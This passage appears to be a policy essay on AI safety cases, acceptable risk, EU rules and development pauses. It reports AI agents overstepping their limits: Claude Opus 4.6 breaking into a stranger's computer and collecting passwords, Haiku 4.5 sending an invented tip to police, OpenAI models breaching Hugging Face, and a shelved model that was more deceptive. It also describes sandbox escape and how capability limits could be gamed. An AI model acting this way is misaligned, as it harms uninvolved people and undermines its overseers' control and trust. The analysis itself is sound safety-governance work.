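METR had reached similar verdicts before. METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic's report that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, and it too relied partly on that model's limited capabilities. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of its own tests and because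 nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

A safety case is meant to justify the decision before the system has a track record. If the argument is poor and reviewers accept the conclusion mainly for other reasons, the case has not justified the decision, even if the conclusion is right. A similar case for the next model will then be no more reliable.

### When limited capabilities stop being a reason

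An argument from limited capabilities gets weaker with each more capable model. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous aims, a 40% chance that the safeguards would miss it acting on them, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it could then cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is

0.05 × 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000.

If the next model has a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1 in 500. To return to 1 in 50,000 through better safeguards alone, the developer would have to cut the safeguards' miss rate from 40% to 0.4%. Demonstrating that rate would take about 750 realistic attempts without a miss, by the rule of three. The attempts would have to come from a model that was really trying, and a more capable model would probably also be harder to catch.

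The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research.

AI models change so quickly that a review may be out of date when it appears. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. By the time of the review, Anthropic had finished training two more models. An offshore operator can rely on last year's safety case because the platform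 is mostly the same, but an AI developer with a new model has to show that the old argument still covers it or provide a new one.

Outsiders also can't check all of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but the public has to trust METR for much of the argument.

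### What OpenAI counts as enough

OpenAI's standard is also a judgement rather than a number. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a highly capable model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how OpenAI now decides what is sufficient. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can access.

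During training, OpenAI assumes it can't yet fully rely on the model's aims, so it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring. The training environment has no live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out of it. Once employees or customers use the model, it needs wider access, so the safety argument has to rely more on its good behaviour.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A central service called Control Room can cut off a job's access to the model within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and if the service fails, no research job can use the model. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledging how hard it is to make them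 as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

An incident in September shows how quickly the evidence can change. OpenAI had been tightening its research systems since its models broke into Hugging Face in July. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access through a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Until somebody found the mistake, any safety case that assumed the network was sealed was wrong, even if the rest of it was carefully argued.

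These safeguards use resources, so a version of the ALARP question applies even though no law requires anyone to consider it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. Nobody can judge whether another 20% would be grossly disproportionate without some idea of how many dangerous actions it would catch.

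### Acceptable to whom, under European law

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must reduce risks in the same order as the ISO/IEC guide, starting with design as far as technically feasible. They must ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". They must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds they set in advance.

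Article 9 gives no figure for acceptable risk and doesn't specify who decides whether a risk is acceptable. In practice the supplier usually decides, and for most high-risk systems it also assesses its own compliance. Neither Article 9 nor the Act's rule on human oversight applies yet.

General-purpose models come under separate rules. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, and loss of control is one of the risks that signatories must assess. For each risk, they define levels, mainly by what a model can do, and explain when they would consider the risk acceptable. They must include a safety margin in case their tests are wrong or their safeguards work less well than expected. If the risk is unacceptable with that margin included,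 they may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until they have reduced the risk.

This is stricter than Article 9 because it explicitly requires companies to stop if they fail the test. But each company still proposes its own test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly rely on developers' own safety frameworks to hold them accountable, and examines what those frameworks commit the companies to do.

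Some companies keep their legal commitments separate from their own policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under rules such as the AI Act, while its Preparedness Framework covers the company's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objects that its equivalent compliance document has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally (recounted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). If that is right, the gap is serious, because the worst known incidents began in internal tests.

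### People who had no say

The HSE's limit for the public is ten times as strict as its limit for workers. A worker knows the job's dangers, is paid and can leave, at least in principle. Someone who lives next to the plant may have none of these advantages. In the laboratory, the technician may agree to work beside the arm, but nobody asks the people upstairs whether they accept the risk of fire.

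AI agents can put anyone with a computer on the internet at risk. In the earliest of Anthropic's incidents, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own target and tried eight times to abandon the task but couldn't. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model then found a stranger's machine on the internet, took it for part of the exercise, and used a password it found there to become an administrator. It collected more passwords and viewed one person's private information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) confirms that the company has notified everyone affected, but it did so months later.

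In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to demonstrate how to use web pages. It found one about an unsolved murder, filled in the page's form with an invented tip and sent it to the police. The message was classified as spam and never reached the investigators, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). The harm was small partly because of luck. Neither the police nor the victim's family had agreed to take part in a software test.

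The companies currently accept these risks on everyone's behalf. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a group of senior staff recommend safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversee them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, says that Anthropic's chief executive, chief science officer, board and a trust that helps to govern the company can veto big advances in capability. All of them have a duty to their company or its mission, and none represents the owner of the machine that Opus 4.6 broke into.

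Victims can go to court, which gives developers a reason to be careful about harms that a court can trace and put a price on. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who specialises in cybersecurity, told SC Media that prosecutors would have to investigate if a victim of an AI agent filed a criminal complaint. Legal liability is much less useful against a catastrophe, because the company could not pay the damages and there might be no functioning court to hear the case.

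Asking everyone for permission isn't workable either. People also impose risks on strangers by driving, and outsiders share AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Societies normally handle this through governments, which set limits and can answer to voters for them. OpenAI accepts this in principle, saying in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* that whether to proceed with AI that improves itself must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". No such choice preceded the Hugging Face breach. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that David Krueger, who founded a group that wants to end the race to build such systems, told critics and supporters of OpenAI's disclosure that he would celebrate "when they stop putting my life at risk".

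An offshore regulator can refuse a safety case and keep the platform closed. Under a similar arrangement for AI, an outside body with full access to the evidence could block a model before anyone trained or used it. METR has had much of this access but has no power to block a model.

### Waiting until the safeguards are ready

If the remaining risk is too high and nobody can reduce it soon, the developer can wait. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026. According to OpenAI's announcement, it stopped some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until 28 August. An 11-day halt followed in September.

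OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest sign that a developer's acceptance test can stop a release, although OpenAI set the test and could have changed it.

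On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research.

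The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments and other companies' work continue during the delay. The delay could still be worthwhile if engineers use it to fix known weaknesses before the new model exists, because the time they have for those fixes depends on when this model arrives, not on when the whole industry reaches some level of capability.

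Competition makes longer delays harder because a company that waits alone bears all the disadvantages of waiting. Calvin criticises Anthropic for dropping its earlier commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable, while Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility.

### Tying capability limits to safeguards

OpenAI proposed a way round this on the day of Amodei's announcement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise them as safety methods improve. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* explains that a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the models. If developers shared the same thresholds,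 a cautious company would no longer fall behind its competitors by waiting.

The thresholds need a measure of capability, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word-piece a probability *p*ᵢ at each of *N* places in a text, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct word-piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A model that predicts better has a lower perplexity. The measure takes little compute, gives a single number, and doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as most benchmarks.

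Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success on practice tasks.

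These objections are connected. Models learn to predict text in the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning comes later and can make a model far better at tasks such as breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting text. A developer close to a perplexity limit could therefore stop improving prediction and use its computing power for reinforcement learning instead, which would keep the model within the limit while its dangerous skills grew. Models also learn to exploit flaws in their tests during reinforcement learning, so the limit could encourage the kind of training that most needs watching. A developer could also game the limit by training a model to predict the test text badly while leaving its other abilities alone.

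OpenAI plans to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would catch some of this. But a single measure of intelligence is also poorly suited to governing these safeguards, because sandboxes and human reviewers become unreliable at different points, depending on how well the model can find software flaws or mislead people. Thresholds based on those skills would be harder to agree on and would need new tests as models improved, but they would show a developer which safeguard it had to replace before going further.
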